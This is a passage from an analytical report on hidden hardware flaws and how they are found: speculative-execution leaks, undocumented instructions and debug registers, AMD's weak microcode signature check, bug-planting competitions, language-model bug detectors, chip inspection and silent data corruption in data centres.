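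Oleksenko and colleagues thought the leak between virtual machines could have a high impact, but AMD rated it "medium", according to TechSpot. AMD argues that an attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine, and usually has to make the victim repeat the same operation many times. This is less reassuring for cloud providers than for home users, because cloud providers let customers they don't know run programs on their machines.

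Later research suggests that AMD's explanation was incomplete. AMD had described the microtag as a hash of the virtual address, the address a program uses before the processor translates it into a physical location. *SKYFALL*, an attack that AMD gave a vulnerability number in 2026, relies on the discovery that the core also computes microtags from physical addresses and addresses internal to the processor. Together with gaps in AMD's fixes, this behavior let someone who controls a server's privileged software read data from confidential virtual machines, which are supposed to be unreadable even to the server's owner. The attack also exposed decrypted microcode and the memory of System Management Mode.

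AMD's cache designers must have known which addresses they had connected to the hash circuit. The people who analysed the leak in 2025 may not have known this, or may not have seen that it mattered. Either way, a company can have all the relevant facts and still publish an incomplete account of a flaw, because the facts are spread among different specialists.

### New Spectre attacks in 2026

After 2018, chipmakers added defences that clear or isolate the branch predictor before sensitive code runs. In August 2026, researchers at MIT showed that an attacker can sometimes interfere after the predictor is cleared but before the processor uses it again. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* reports that on AMD processors this gap is two instructions long and typically lasts tens of nanoseconds. The attack, called TONTOU, uses a timer to interrupt the kernel within the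 gap. On a Zen 2 processor running Linux, it obtained the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts, which took about 18 minutes each. AMD has released a patch for Linux. Intel plans no further defences because it thinks a real attack would depend on too many conditions.

In the same month, researchers in Germany and Belgium demonstrated all the major variants of Spectre on RISC-V processors from SiFive and T-Head. RISC-V has a simple instruction set, but these cores run instructions out of order and predict branches for speed, so they leak for the same reasons as Intel's. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* says the result challenges the assumption that simpler architectures are immune, an assumption that confuses the ISA with the microarchitecture. Spectre had been public for more than eight years by then, so the manufacturers almost certainly knew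 about the general problem, although they may not have tested their own cores for it.

A third attack, Branch Target Reuse, became public in September. Web browsers and other programs often generate machine code as they run, delete it, and later put new code at the same addresses. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* explains that the predictor may still hold a jump target stored for the old code. The processor can then jump speculatively into the middle of a new instruction, where the same bytes have a different meaning. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) names three manufacturers in its headline, but the two exploits that TechRadar describes are for Linux on Intel processors. The flaw appears only when software reuses an address and hardware keeps its old prediction. Both behaviors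 are normal, and neither the programmers nor the chip designers were responsible for the combination.

The attacks leak data at very different speeds. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Spectre v2 mitigations* gives the figure for TONTOU and puts the attack's accuracy at about 92 per cent. The last column is calculated by division.

| Attack | Processor | Speed | Time to read one gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
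| TONTOU | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes per second | 5.8 years |
| Spectre on RISC-V | T-Head Xuantie C910 | 338 bytes per second | 34 days |
| Branch Target Reuse | Intel Raptor Cove | 5.7 kilobytes per second | 2 days |

An attacker rarely needs to read as much as a gigabyte. A 128-bit encryption key is only 16 bytes, and even with TONTOU, an attacker who had located the key could read it in about three seconds.

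Published attacks are a selected sample, so three in two months don't show that chips are becoming less secure. Researchers choose chips they can buy, concentrate on mechanisms that have leaked before, and seldom publish failed attacks. Better tools also uncover leaks that existed all along. A successful attack proves that a particular chip had a particular gap, but nobody can calculate from such attacks what share of chips leak or how many leaks an average chip contains. If few outsiders can run their own programs on a chip, it may have no known leaks only because nobody has looked for them.

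Oleksenko and colleagues come closer to giving a rate, because they report how many programs they ran and what they found. But they chose the six processors themselves and focused on situations where at least one known type of leak could occur. They also repeated their successful searches ten times with different random programs, and the tool missed the leak in 4 per cent of these repeats. It probably misses a larger share of all leaks, since this figure covers only leaks it had found at least once.

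### Instructions missing from the manuals

Besides leaks, which are side effects of circuits doing their official job, researchers have found functions that the public manuals do not mention. Domas (2017), in *Breaking the x86 ISA*, searched for hidden instructions in processors that use x86, Intel's and AMD's instruction set. An x86 instruction can be up to 15 bytes long, which allows 256¹⁵ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, far too many to test them all.

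Domas reduced the number by measuring each instruction's length. He placed the first byte of a candidate at the end of a region of memory from which the processor may run code, and the remaining bytes in a region from which it may not. If the processor raised an error because it needed a byte from the second region, he moved the candidate back by one byte and tried again. Once the error stopped, the number of bytes in the first region was the instruction's length. He then increased the last byte of the instruction by one and repeated the process. Bytes that only contain data, such as a number to be added, usually don't change the length, so the search could skip most of their values, which left about 100 million candidates.

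The search program compared the processor's behaviour with the output of a disassembler, a program that translates machine code into readable instructions. If the processor accepted an instruction that the disassembler did not recognise, the instruction was probably undocumented. Domas tested nine processors and found undocumented instructions in chips from every major manufacturer.

The manufacturers probably knew about most of these instructions. Intel added several groups to its manuals in 2014 and 2016, although its processors had accepted them for years. One group consists of reserved instructions that do nothing, presumably to leave room for future ones. Domas suspected that others duplicated documented instructions. Designers can create duplicates unintentionally, for example if they save a few gates by making the chip ignore a bit that no documented instruction needs. VIA, another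 manufacturer, does not publish full manuals, so whether an instruction on its chips counts as undocumented depends partly on whether Intel and AMD had documented it.

Other results are better evidence that a manufacturer had missed something. Some AMD processors reported the wrong error when an invalid instruction crossed into forbidden memory, which contradicted AMD's specification. AMD seems to have noticed this at about the same time as Domas, and in March 2017 it changed the manual to allow the behaviour. On a processor that Domas did not name, a single instruction from an ordinary program froze the whole machine. He withheld the details because the manufacturer needed more time to respond. The manufacturer seems unlikely to have knowingly sold a processor that any program could freeze, but Domas does not report what it knew.

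He calls the search exhaustive, but it can show that an instruction exists without showing everything the instruction does. It started each instruction with the registers set to zero, so an add instruction that switched off memory protection for one particular pair of inputs would have looked normal.

### Unknown registers in Apple's chips

In 2023 researchers at the security company Kaspersky analysed an attack on their own iPhones and named it Operation Triangulation. It began with an invisible iMessage attachment and used four previously unknown flaws. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) could explain all but one step. Recent iPhones have hardware that protects the most sensitive parts of the kernel's memory, even from an attacker who can already write to the rest. In the unexplained step, the attackers got around this protection by writing to hardware registers (addresses through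 which software controls a device on the chip) that Apple's firmware never used.

Larin and colleagues found no mention of the addresses in Apple's firmware, device descriptions or public source code. The addresses lay close to those of the graphics coprocessor, which crashed when the researchers tried to access the registers. They found the same feature in the M1 chip in Apple's Mac computers, where macOS did not use it either. The exploit supported five generations of iPhone chips, from the A12 to the A16.

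Anyone using the feature had to supply a 20-bit code with each 64-byte block of data. Larin and colleagues first took the code for a simple form of protection against unauthorised use. In January 2024, after the hardware expert Hector Martin had examined it, they corrected this and identified it as an error-correcting code, which is extra bits that hardware stores with data to detect and repair bits that have flipped. The sizes fit this explanation, because the 20 bits consist of two 10-bit codes, each for 32 bytes (256 bits) of data, and a standard code that corrects one wrong bit and detects two needs exactly 10 extra bits for 256 bits.

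Larin and colleagues concluded that the feature writes directly to a cache and was probably meant for debugging. If so, it was ordinary test circuitry left accessible in a finished product. Someone at Apple or one of its suppliers must have known about the circuit, because its working error-correcting code had to be designed deliberately. The people responsible for memory protection may not have known that the circuit could bypass it. Apple later blocked access to the addresses, but gave the blocked regions names that don't describe their purpose.

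No outsider has explained how the attackers learned to use the feature. They could have worked out the code by experiment, but they would also have needed the right registers, the order in which to use them, and a reason to suspect that the feature existed. A leaked document or an old version of the firmware would explain their knowledge more easily. Some readers of the Kaspersky article suspected that Apple had built the feature to help a spy agency. The feature is weak evidence for a deliberate back door, because an ordinary debugging circuit would look the same from outside.

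### A published key in AMD's processors

AMD's processors accept new microcode only if it carries a valid signature from AMD. Researchers at Google found a way to forge these signatures and reported it to AMD in September 2024. AMD and Google made the flaw public in February 2025, after a computer maker accidentally mentioned the fix on its website.

AMD's signature on a microcode patch covers a short value that the processor calculates from the patch, so it must be practically impossible to find another patch with the same value. Cryptographers designed secure hash functions for this purpose, but AMD used CMAC, a function with a secret key that is meant to let two parties who share the key check each other's messages. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that anyone who has the key can change a patch and then calculate a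 correction that restores the original value. Every processor that checks patches this way has to contain the same key, so an attacker needs to extract it from only one chip.

Rizzo, Janke and colleagues at Google extracted the key from an old Zen 1 processor and found that it was an example from a publication by NIST, the American standards institute. AMD had used the same key up to at least Zen 4. The researchers report that they could then run any microcode on these processors and change what x86 instructions do. An attacker needs high privileges on the machine to load microcode, so the flaw mainly threatens people who use a computer that someone else controls.

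Outsiders had to work out how AMD's processors check a patch, but AMD knew the method and had chosen the key. Its engineers took the key from a public document, so they apparently didn't realise that the method was safe only if the key stayed secret. This was a misunderstanding of cryptography rather than of a complicated circuit, and one competent reviewer could have spotted it on paper.

Ordinary tests had little chance of finding the flaw. The processor accepted genuine patches and would have rejected almost any patch that a tester had altered at random, since a random change leaves CMAC's 128-bit result the same only about once in 2¹²⁸ tries. A formal proof that the processor computed CMAC correctly would also have succeeded, because the specification itself called for the wrong function.

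The flaw has also been hard to repair, because the faulty check is part of the mechanism that AMD uses for repairs. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and says that owners need new firmware from their computer's manufacturer as well as an operating system update. Without that firmware, the processor can't verify AMD's new signatures, so it can't load microcode newer than October 2025, including fixes for any leaks that researchers discover later.

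## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Security researchers can't say what share of a chip's flaws they have found, because nobody has a complete list. Experimenters can get around this by planting flaws themselves. If they hide 20 bugs in a design and a team finds 12, the team has missed 40 per cent, though it may do worse on kinds of bug that nobody thought to plant. Researchers can run a similar test on a chip in which they have mapped every transistor, by comparing a method's results with what the chip contains.

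### Bugs planted in an open design

In *HardFails* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2019), researchers from two universities and Intel planted bugs in the RTL of open-source RISC-V SoCs. They modelled many of the bugs on published security flaws and others on mistakes that hardware security engineers had caught before manufacture. In 2018 they invited teams to look for the bugs in Hack@DAC, a three-month competition. Fifty-four teams took part, 7 from industry and 47 from universities.

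The teams received the RTL and three security goals: ordinary programs must not gain extra privileges, the debugging port must resist an attacker with physical access to the device, and software must not be able to disable the chip. For each bug, a team had to say where it was, explain what an attacker could do with it, and propose a fix.

The published results cover 31 bugs in an SoC called PULPissimo. The organisers planted 21 of them. The other ten were already in the original design, and the organisers learned of them from the participants, so even in this experiment the list of right answers was incomplete at the start. Counting those ten overstates how well the teams did, because an unplanted bug was listed only if somebody found it. The teams found 19 of the 31 bugs, but only 10 of the 21 planted ones.

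Dessouky and colleagues then looked for the same 31 bugs with JasperGold, a formal verification product that Intel and many other chip companies use. The tool detected 15 of them, even though the researchers had the advantage of already knowing where each bug was.

| Who found the bug | Number of bugs |
|---|---|
| Both the teams and the formal tool | 8 |
| Only the teams | 11 |
| Only the formal tool | 7 |
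| Neither | 5 |

These counts may be off by one or two. For example, the paper's results table lists two bugs as missed by the teams, but according to its text, one team found both by running test programs on the processor.

The teams also had less than three months to search PULPissimo. They spent the first two months on a simpler SoC, and PULPissimo was the design for the final, which lasted eight hours. A company would have far more time to examine its own chip, but the chip would also be far more complicated, and its engineers would not have been told that it contained security bugs.

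### Why the teams and the tool missed bugs

Every team read the code by hand, and most eventually relied on this and simulation. They started with parts that sounded important for security, such as the debugging circuits. Most teams easily found a mistake where the code used the constant PULP_SEC, which was always 1, instead of PULP_SECURE. The name drew their attention, and someone who wanted to hide a change would presumably choose a less noticeable one.

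Another bug was in the circuit that checks the debugging password. It compared only 31 of the password's 32 bits, so it accepted exactly one wrong password among about 4.3 billion. A tester trying random wrong passwords would almost certainly see them all rejected. The teams missed this bug, but the formal tool caught it because the rule is easy to state (accept only the correct password) and the tool searches for an exception. The teams also missed an overflow in the register that steps through the password's bits, partly because the circuit's many other bugs masked it.

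The formal tool mostly failed for a different reason. It needs a property, a precise statement of what must always hold, and the researchers could write suitable properties for only 17 of the 31 bugs. The tool caught 15 of those 17. Writing the properties was therefore the hardest step, even though the researchers knew exactly what was wrong, which engineers on a real project would not. The tool also ran out of memory and crashed when the researchers loaded the whole SoC, so they had to choose which parts to include for each bug.

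The five bugs that everyone missed are not especially exotic:

- a cryptographic unit that doesn't work
- a weak hash function in the same unit
- an encryption key stored in unprotected memory
- a security-enhanced core that nobody can switch on
- an "enable" signal for the general-purpose pins that always reads 1

Nobody could have found the misplaced key from the RTL alone, because firmware decides which parts of memory to protect. The teams and the tool examined the hardware without its firmware. The weak hash function resembles AMD's mistake with CMAC, because the circuit may correctly compute a function that was the wrong choice.

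Dessouky and colleagues stress that bugs are hard to find when they involve several modules, the separate pieces of RTL from which engineers build a design. Their results don't clearly support this. The teams found bugs of both kinds at similar rates, 9 of the 16 that involved several modules and 10 of the 15 that involved one. The formal tool caught 12 of the 16 multi-module bugs but only 3 of the 15 single-module bugs, probably because the researchers couldn't write properties for many of the single-module bugs. However, three of the five bugs that everyone missed involved at least 24 modules. The experiment included too few bugs to show how much the number of modules matters.

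The tool also couldn't express rules about timing. While reading the RTL of Ariane, a more advanced RISC-V processor, the researchers noticed that a program gets an error after a different number of clock cycles when it tries to read forbidden memory than when it tries to read an unused address. By timing the errors, a program can learn which addresses are in use, which helps an attacker get past defences that place data at random addresses. The developers acknowledged the leak. To prove there was no such leak, engineers would have had to model at least seven modules together and count clock cycles in all of them.

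### AI bug finders

The competition has continued, with offshoots at other conferences. Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, describe taking part in 2024 and 2025, when the organisers hid bugs in OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip. They combined simulation, formal verification, automatically generated tests, programs that flag suspicious code, and language models. They treated a model's suggestion only as a candidate until a simulation or a formal tool confirmed it.

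Language models could help write security properties, the step that gave Dessouky and colleagues the most trouble. *LASA* (2025) presents a system in which a model writes these properties for a formal tool to check. The system identified five bugs in the 2024 competition design. A model can therefore write some useful properties, but we can't infer from five successes how often it would miss a bug.

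High scores in these competitions may also overstate how well detectors find bugs. *AttackonCTF* (Rostami, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors based on language models caught 83 per cent of the bugs in competition designs, but did so by spotting differences in the text of the code rather than by reasoning about security. The designs are altered copies of public ones, so a model that has seen the original may just notice which lines have changed. The researchers then rewrote the code so that it looked different but worked the same, and added harmless changes as decoys. Rewriting a tenth of the code cut the models' accuracy by 50 per cent, and rewriting all of it by 78.6 per cent. If these are relative reductions, a full rewrite lowered the detection rate from 83 to about 18 per cent. A new design has no clean original for a model to compare it with, so the lower figure is probably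 the better guide to how these detectors would do on one.

*Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by using real bugs that engineers fixed only after the models' training data ended. Its system searches roots of trust, the chips or parts of chips that check a computer's software as it starts and vouch for it to others. Several AI agents examine the code, and another tries to refute their findings. For each bug that survives, a further agent writes a test that runs in the project's own test system and triggers the bug.

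The known bugs were 34 security flaws in the firmware of Caliptra, a root of trust for data centre chips. The system found 10 of them with the model Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. The best simpler system found 7 and 12, respectively. Even the best combination missed half of the bugs, all of which people had already found by other means. Because the bugs were in firmware, the result is only indirect evidence about how well AI can check RTL.

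With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agents that read the code found 18 of the 34 bugs, but the system's reviews then wrongly dismissed 8 of those as false alarms or harmless. The system did raise very few false alarms. Caliptra's maintainers judged 24 of its findings from another scan with the same model, without being told which system had produced them, and confirmed all 24. More lenient reviews would presumably have kept more of the real bugs but also let through more false ones. Results also vary by chance from scan to scan. Across five scans with this model, 16 of 25 issues turned up in only one scan, so a team that runs the system once will miss bugs that another run would find.

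The system needs information about what each project's designers intended. For instance, OpenTitan's code represents true and false as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1D4 instead of 1 and 0. The two numbers differ in eight bits, so an attacker who flips a single bit can't turn "false" into "true". An agent without this background may report such precautions as mistakes or overlook a missing one. MacDonald and colleagues therefore give every agent a description of up to 90 lines that lists what the project must protect and from whom. As with formal verification, a mistake in that description could lead the agents to miss a bug.

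Maintainers also confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs in firmware and RTL from three projects. This is the system's most useful result for those projects, but MacDonald and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure what share of the unknown bugs the system found.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

Comparing the code with a clean original defeats the purpose of a competition, but comparison with an original is a sensible way to check whether a foundry has made the chip its customer ordered. A foundry could in principle insert a hardware trojan, which is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's design or manufacture, after the customer has sent in the layout.

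In 2023 Endres Puschner, Steffen Becker and colleagues tested whether inspectors could find such changes by photographing the chip. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, one of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed several chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the team had both the chips and the design files. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing technology, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

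The team couldn't add trojans to finished chips, so Moos made small changes to the design files instead, which created the same kind of mismatch between design and chip as a trojan would. His colleagues then searched for the changes without knowing what or where they were.

The researchers first used chemicals and mechanical tools to expose the lowest layers of each chip, which contain the ready-made logic cells called standard cells. They took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope and aligned them precisely with the layout. Software then compared the picture of each cell with the layout's cell in the same position. For example, if the layout had an OR gate where the chip had an AND gate, the shapes would differ and the software would flag the cell.

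| Generation | Changes missed |
|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0 |
| 65 nm | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0 |
| 28 nm | 3 |

In total, the team found 37 of the 40 changes. The software raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or about one for every 3,000 cells. All About Circuits seems to attribute all 500 to the three older generations. If so, the false-alarm rate at 28 nanometres is unknown. On the 28-nanometre chip, a hair or a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expect that a clean room, a microscope built for photographing chips and better software would improve the results.

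People can check 500 alarms by hand. If each change affected one cell, about one alarm in 15 was real. The same rate of false alarms per cell would be a serious problem on a large chip. An accelerator with 3 billion standard cells, a plausible number for a chip with hundreds of billions of transistors, would produce about a million false alarms.

The method also depends on a layout file that the inspectors can trust. The software reports a mismatch but doesn't show whether the chip or the file was altered. In this experiment, the chips were genuine and the files were wrong. If an attacker changes the design before the layout goes to the foundry, for instance in a block from an outside supplier, the chip will match its layout and the software will find nothing. It will miss every honest design error for the same reason. The debugging registers in Apple's chips were almost certainly in Apple's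 layout, so this inspection would have passed them.

Even with a trustworthy file, the inspection has gaps. The team compared only the area with standard cells, so it would have missed a change to a memory block and might have missed a change to the wiring in the layers above. A chip prepared this way presumably can't be used afterwards, so the pictures give direct evidence about that chip but not about the ones a customer installs. Moos also didn't have to build a working trojan. A real attacker would have to fit one in without breaking the chip, which might require larger changes that are easier to see, but could also try to choose a change that this inspection would miss.

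The most advanced chips have far smaller features than 28 nanometres. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes an experiment with 7-nanometre technology in which four teams, totalling 23 designers, tried to make layouts hard to tamper with, while three experts tried to insert trojans. Even the best-optimised layouts kept some weaknesses that the experts could exploit, so customers can't rely on a careful layout to keep trojans out. The experiment didn't measure how many of those trojans a microscope would reveal.

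### A processor mapped to the last transistor

Inspectors in Bochum knew from the layout what each cell was for. A harder test is to give researchers a chip's complete wiring and every signal inside it, and see whether they can work out how it operates. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this with the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. They wanted to test neuroscience's methods on a system that people understand at every level, from the program down to the transistors.

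They could do this because Visual6502 had already mapped the chip. The group dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through ordinary light microscopes, and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors. It inferred another 1,018 transistors of a simpler type from the rest of the circuit. The resulting simulation computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate enough to run the original games.

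Jonas and Kording ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. For their main experiment, they copied a method from brain research, in which scientists study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. They disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
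|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly wrong, but this makes no difference to the argument.

The 6502 has no circuits for particular games. Its transistors form general-purpose parts, such as adders and registers, which every program shares. A researcher who didn't know this might conclude that some of the 186 transistors in the second row are "*Donkey Kong* transistors". For example, suppose that a transistor carries a 1 from the seventh bit of a sum to the eighth. If *Donkey Kong* adds large numbers before it draws its first picture and *Pitfall* adds only small ones, disabling this transistor will stop only *Donkey Kong*. The experiment correctly shows that the game needs the transistor, but it doesn't show what the transistor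 does.

The other methods also found real patterns that did little to explain the processor:

- Software that sorted part of the chip's transistors by their connections found several "types". All of them are physically the same kind of transistor, used in different places.
- Some transistors switched more often when the latest point on the screen had a certain brightness, as some brain cells respond to certain images. None of the five that the researchers examined had any direct role in setting the brightness.
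- Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings. They were by-products of the computation.
- A statistical test of which areas influence which others correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds results. For *Pitfall*, it missed the equally real influence in the other direction.
- A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors as six signals picked out the processor's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are important, but they don't reveal how the processor carries out an instruction.

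The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, without the noise and gaps of brain recordings, so lack of data wasn't the problem. The methods look for things that vary together. None of them searched for the hierarchy an engineer uses to explain a processor, in which transistors form gates, gates form adders, and adders help carry out instructions. The games also made the processor harder to analyze because each one uses many parts of it at once.

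Anyone who has the simulation can predict everything the processor will do, down to a single transistor, without knowing that it contains an adder. Predicting a chip's behaviour is therefore quite different from explaining it, at least for a chip small enough to simulate in full.

### Would better experiments have worked?

One objection is that no engineer would investigate a processor by breaking it at random while it runs *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They write that their results would have meant much more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the processor was running, or had known that processors contain adders and looked for one. They blame the failure on the approaches neuroscientists "are currently taking" and don't claim that neuroscientists could never understand the chip.

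A better experiment would use a program that only adds 1 + 1 and checks the answer. A researcher could run it with each transistor disabled in turn, then repeat this with 2 + 2, 4 + 4 and so on. Disabling a transistor that the processor needs for every instruction would stop the program each time, while disabling one that belongs to a single bit of the adder would mostly spoil only the sums that use that bit. After eight such sums, the researcher would have a rough map of the 6502's 8-bit adder.

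There is also good evidence that outsiders can work out how a chip operates. Domas measured the length of undocumented instructions with cleverly chosen tests, and others have read the Pentium's faulty division table from its transistors under a microscope. So the 6502 experiment shows that a complete record of a chip's activity isn't enough by itself to understand the chip, but it doesn't show that outsiders can't understand chips.

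These better experiments all start from a good guess about what the chip contains. The 1 + 1 program works because the researcher already expects an adder and knows which instruction uses it. Someone searching for an undocumented function has no such guess to start from. In the 6502 experiment, a hidden circuit that waited for a rare series of instructions would probably have been among the 1,565 transistors that the games could start without. Those made up 45 per cent of the transistors tested, and most presumably belong to ordinary circuits that the games did not need before their first picture.

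## Wrong results from chips in data centres

A chip can give wrong answers even if it matches its layout exactly and the layout has no design errors. A single copy may have a weak wire or a worn transistor, whereas the design errors that manufacturers publish affect every copy. When hardware gives a wrong result without raising an error signal, engineers call it silent data corruption (SDC). Someone who owns a few computers will probably never notice it, so most of the public evidence comes from companies that run hundreds of thousands of chips.

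### How a correct design can give a wrong sum

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces lasting faults to three causes: defects that factory tests miss, weak spots that fail soon after a chip goes into use, and wear. Some of these faults hold a wire permanently at 0 or 1. Others only slow part of a circuit and are harder to find because the circuit still works most of the time.

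The simple adder with 64 cells shows how this can happen. Suppose the clock allows 1,000 picoseconds for an addition and each cell takes 15 picoseconds to pass on a carry. A carry through all 64 cells takes 960 picoseconds, so the design is correct. But in one copy of the chip, a thin wire slows a single cell to 60 picoseconds. The longest carry now takes 63 × 15 + 60 = 1,005 picoseconds, and the processor stores the sum before its highest bit is right. This happens when a program adds 1 to the largest 64-bit number, but not when it adds 1 + 1, where the carry travels only one cell, or almost any pair of random numbers.

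A slightly higher voltage might make every cell 3 per cent faster. The longest carry would then take about 975 picoseconds, and the same chip would add correctly. If a lower voltage made every cell 5 per cent slower, sums would be wrong whenever a carry passed through the slow cell and at least 60 others. Temperature and age also change the delays, so a chip that passed all its factory tests can start to fail a year later, much as Intel's unstable desktop processors did. These figures are invented, and fast processors use better adders, but every circuit has a slowest path with little time to spare.

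Error-correcting codes (ECC) in memory don't catch such faults, because they only show whether stored bits have changed. If a faulty adder computes 1 + 1 = 0, the chip calculates the code's extra bits from the 0 and stores them with it. The memory later returns the 0 unchanged, so the check passes. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) adds that ECC misses errors on unprotected connections and can fail if three or more bits flip together.

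### Reports from Google, Meta and Alibaba

In 2021 researchers at Google reported that some of their processor cores occasionally miscalculated. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes short-lived errors that manufacturing tests had missed, and links them to smaller features and more complex circuits. Google roughly estimated that there were a few such cores per several thousand machines, similar to the rate that Facebook (now Meta) had reported (Slashdot, *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?*).

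Google's Peter Hochschild also described a core that encrypted data wrongly, so that only the same core could decrypt it. Its decryption errors cancelled out its encryption errors, so a test that encrypted a file, decrypted it on the same core and compared the result with the original would have passed. Engineers need to check the result on a second core to find a fault like this.

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes errors that depended on particular data and were hard to trace. Meta's engineers wrote a short script that reproduced one of them, and when they added it to their regular checks, other machines failed it too. According to Meta (2022), manufacturers typically test a processor for a few hours, and the companies that assemble servers test it for a couple of days at best. Meta now also tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, while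 machines are out of service for maintenance, and runs much shorter tests alongside normal work.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied the problem at Alibaba in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*. The journal version covers more than a million processors. *Slient Data Corruption* [sic], a set of personal notes, gives the share of faulty processors as 3.61 per cent. This is probably a misprint for 3.61 per ten thousand, because the signs % and ‱ look alike and 3.61 per cent would mean more than 36,000 faulty processors. Alibaba found about 90 per cent of the faulty processors (3.262 of the 3.61) before putting them to use and the rest in regular tests afterwards. According to the notes, every microarchitecture in the fleet was affected and newer chips were no better.

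### How many faulty chips a large cluster contains

In July 2025 Meta put the rate of silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. The rate of brief bit flips from cosmic rays had earlier fallen to about one per million devices.

At Meta's rate of one faulty device in 1,000, a cluster of 16,000 devices contains 16 faulty ones on average. If faults were independent, the chance of a cluster having none would be 0.999¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 9 million. But chips from the same batch can share a weakness, which would concentrate faults in some clusters and make clusters without any more common than this calculation suggests.

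Meta doesn't say what period its figure covers, so it could be the share of devices that are faulty at any one time or the share that develop a fault at some point in their lives. If it is the lifetime share, and tests catch 90 per cent of faulty devices before use, as at Alibaba, the cluster will have 1.6 faulty devices on average and a one in five chance of having none. Estimates of the rate also differ. Alibaba's probable rate would give about 6 faulty devices in 16,000, while Mitra and colleagues' estimate of 5,000 defective chips per million would give 80.

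*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to SDC during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated that it had an SDC event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. We can't work out from these counts how many chips were faulty, because one faulty chip can cause several interruptions and an unnoticed error causes none.

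### Defective GPUs at ByteDance

The most detailed account of faulty AI hardware in regular use comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Ten had failed offline tests that used real training workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted training itself.

In each training step, a model makes predictions from a batch of data (the forward pass), and a program calculates how wrong they are (the loss). A backward pass then calculates gradients, which show how each weight should change to reduce the loss. In a large cluster, many groups of GPUs each train a copy of the model on different data. The groups average their gradients before they update the weights, so a wrong number on one GPU can reach every copy.

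Some of the faults looked like software bugs. One GPU gave a wrong remainder when it divided numbers that stand for pieces of text by the size of the model's vocabulary. The remainder should have been smaller than the vocabulary size but evidently wasn't, because a later line of code, which was correct, looked outside a list and crashed. In another case, engineers ran the same training ten times from one checkpoint (a saved state of the training run), and the loss suddenly rose in six of the runs, often at different steps. A bug in the code would normally cause trouble at the same point each time.

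Most of the faults affected only some calculations. Four of the 23 GPUs first showed errors in ordinary matrix multiplication. One gave wrong results only with 32-bit numbers and one only with 64-bit numbers, while the other two gave wrong results in four of the six formats tried. All four were correct in the two 16-bit formats. In another experiment, one GPU gave wrong 32-bit results only when the inputs lay within certain ranges. Its errors were smaller than 0.001, so later calculations could easily hide them.

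The engineers found no other sign of trouble. Error reports, performance counters, clock speeds and thermal limits looked the same on defective GPUs as on healthy ones, and the number of ECC errors was unrelated to the wrong results.

Companies usually look for defective GPUs with diagnostic tools and synthetic tests, such as programs that multiply large matrices over and over. Zheng and colleagues compared several methods on GPUs that they already knew to be defective:

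| Method | Defective GPUs detected |
|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose faults | 37.5% |
| Monitoring the loss and gradients | 25% |
| SDCHunter, ByteDance's own system | 100% |

The best of the first three detected only 37.5 per cent. Hardware Sentinel, a Meta program that looks for suspicious patterns in software failures, detected 17.5 per cent. Meta reports that the program beats test-based methods by 41 per cent in its own data centres, so a method that works well on one company's hardware may work poorly on another's.

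SDCHunter's perfect score means little, because the list of defective GPUs seems to consist of ones it had already detected. All these percentages are whole numbers of GPUs out of 40, which is also how many defective GPUs SDCHunter had found. When the researchers planted errors themselves, it caught 91 per cent of them. The other methods' scores could be too high or too low, because the list omits defective GPUs that nobody has found and perhaps some that failed a standard test and went straight back to the supplier.

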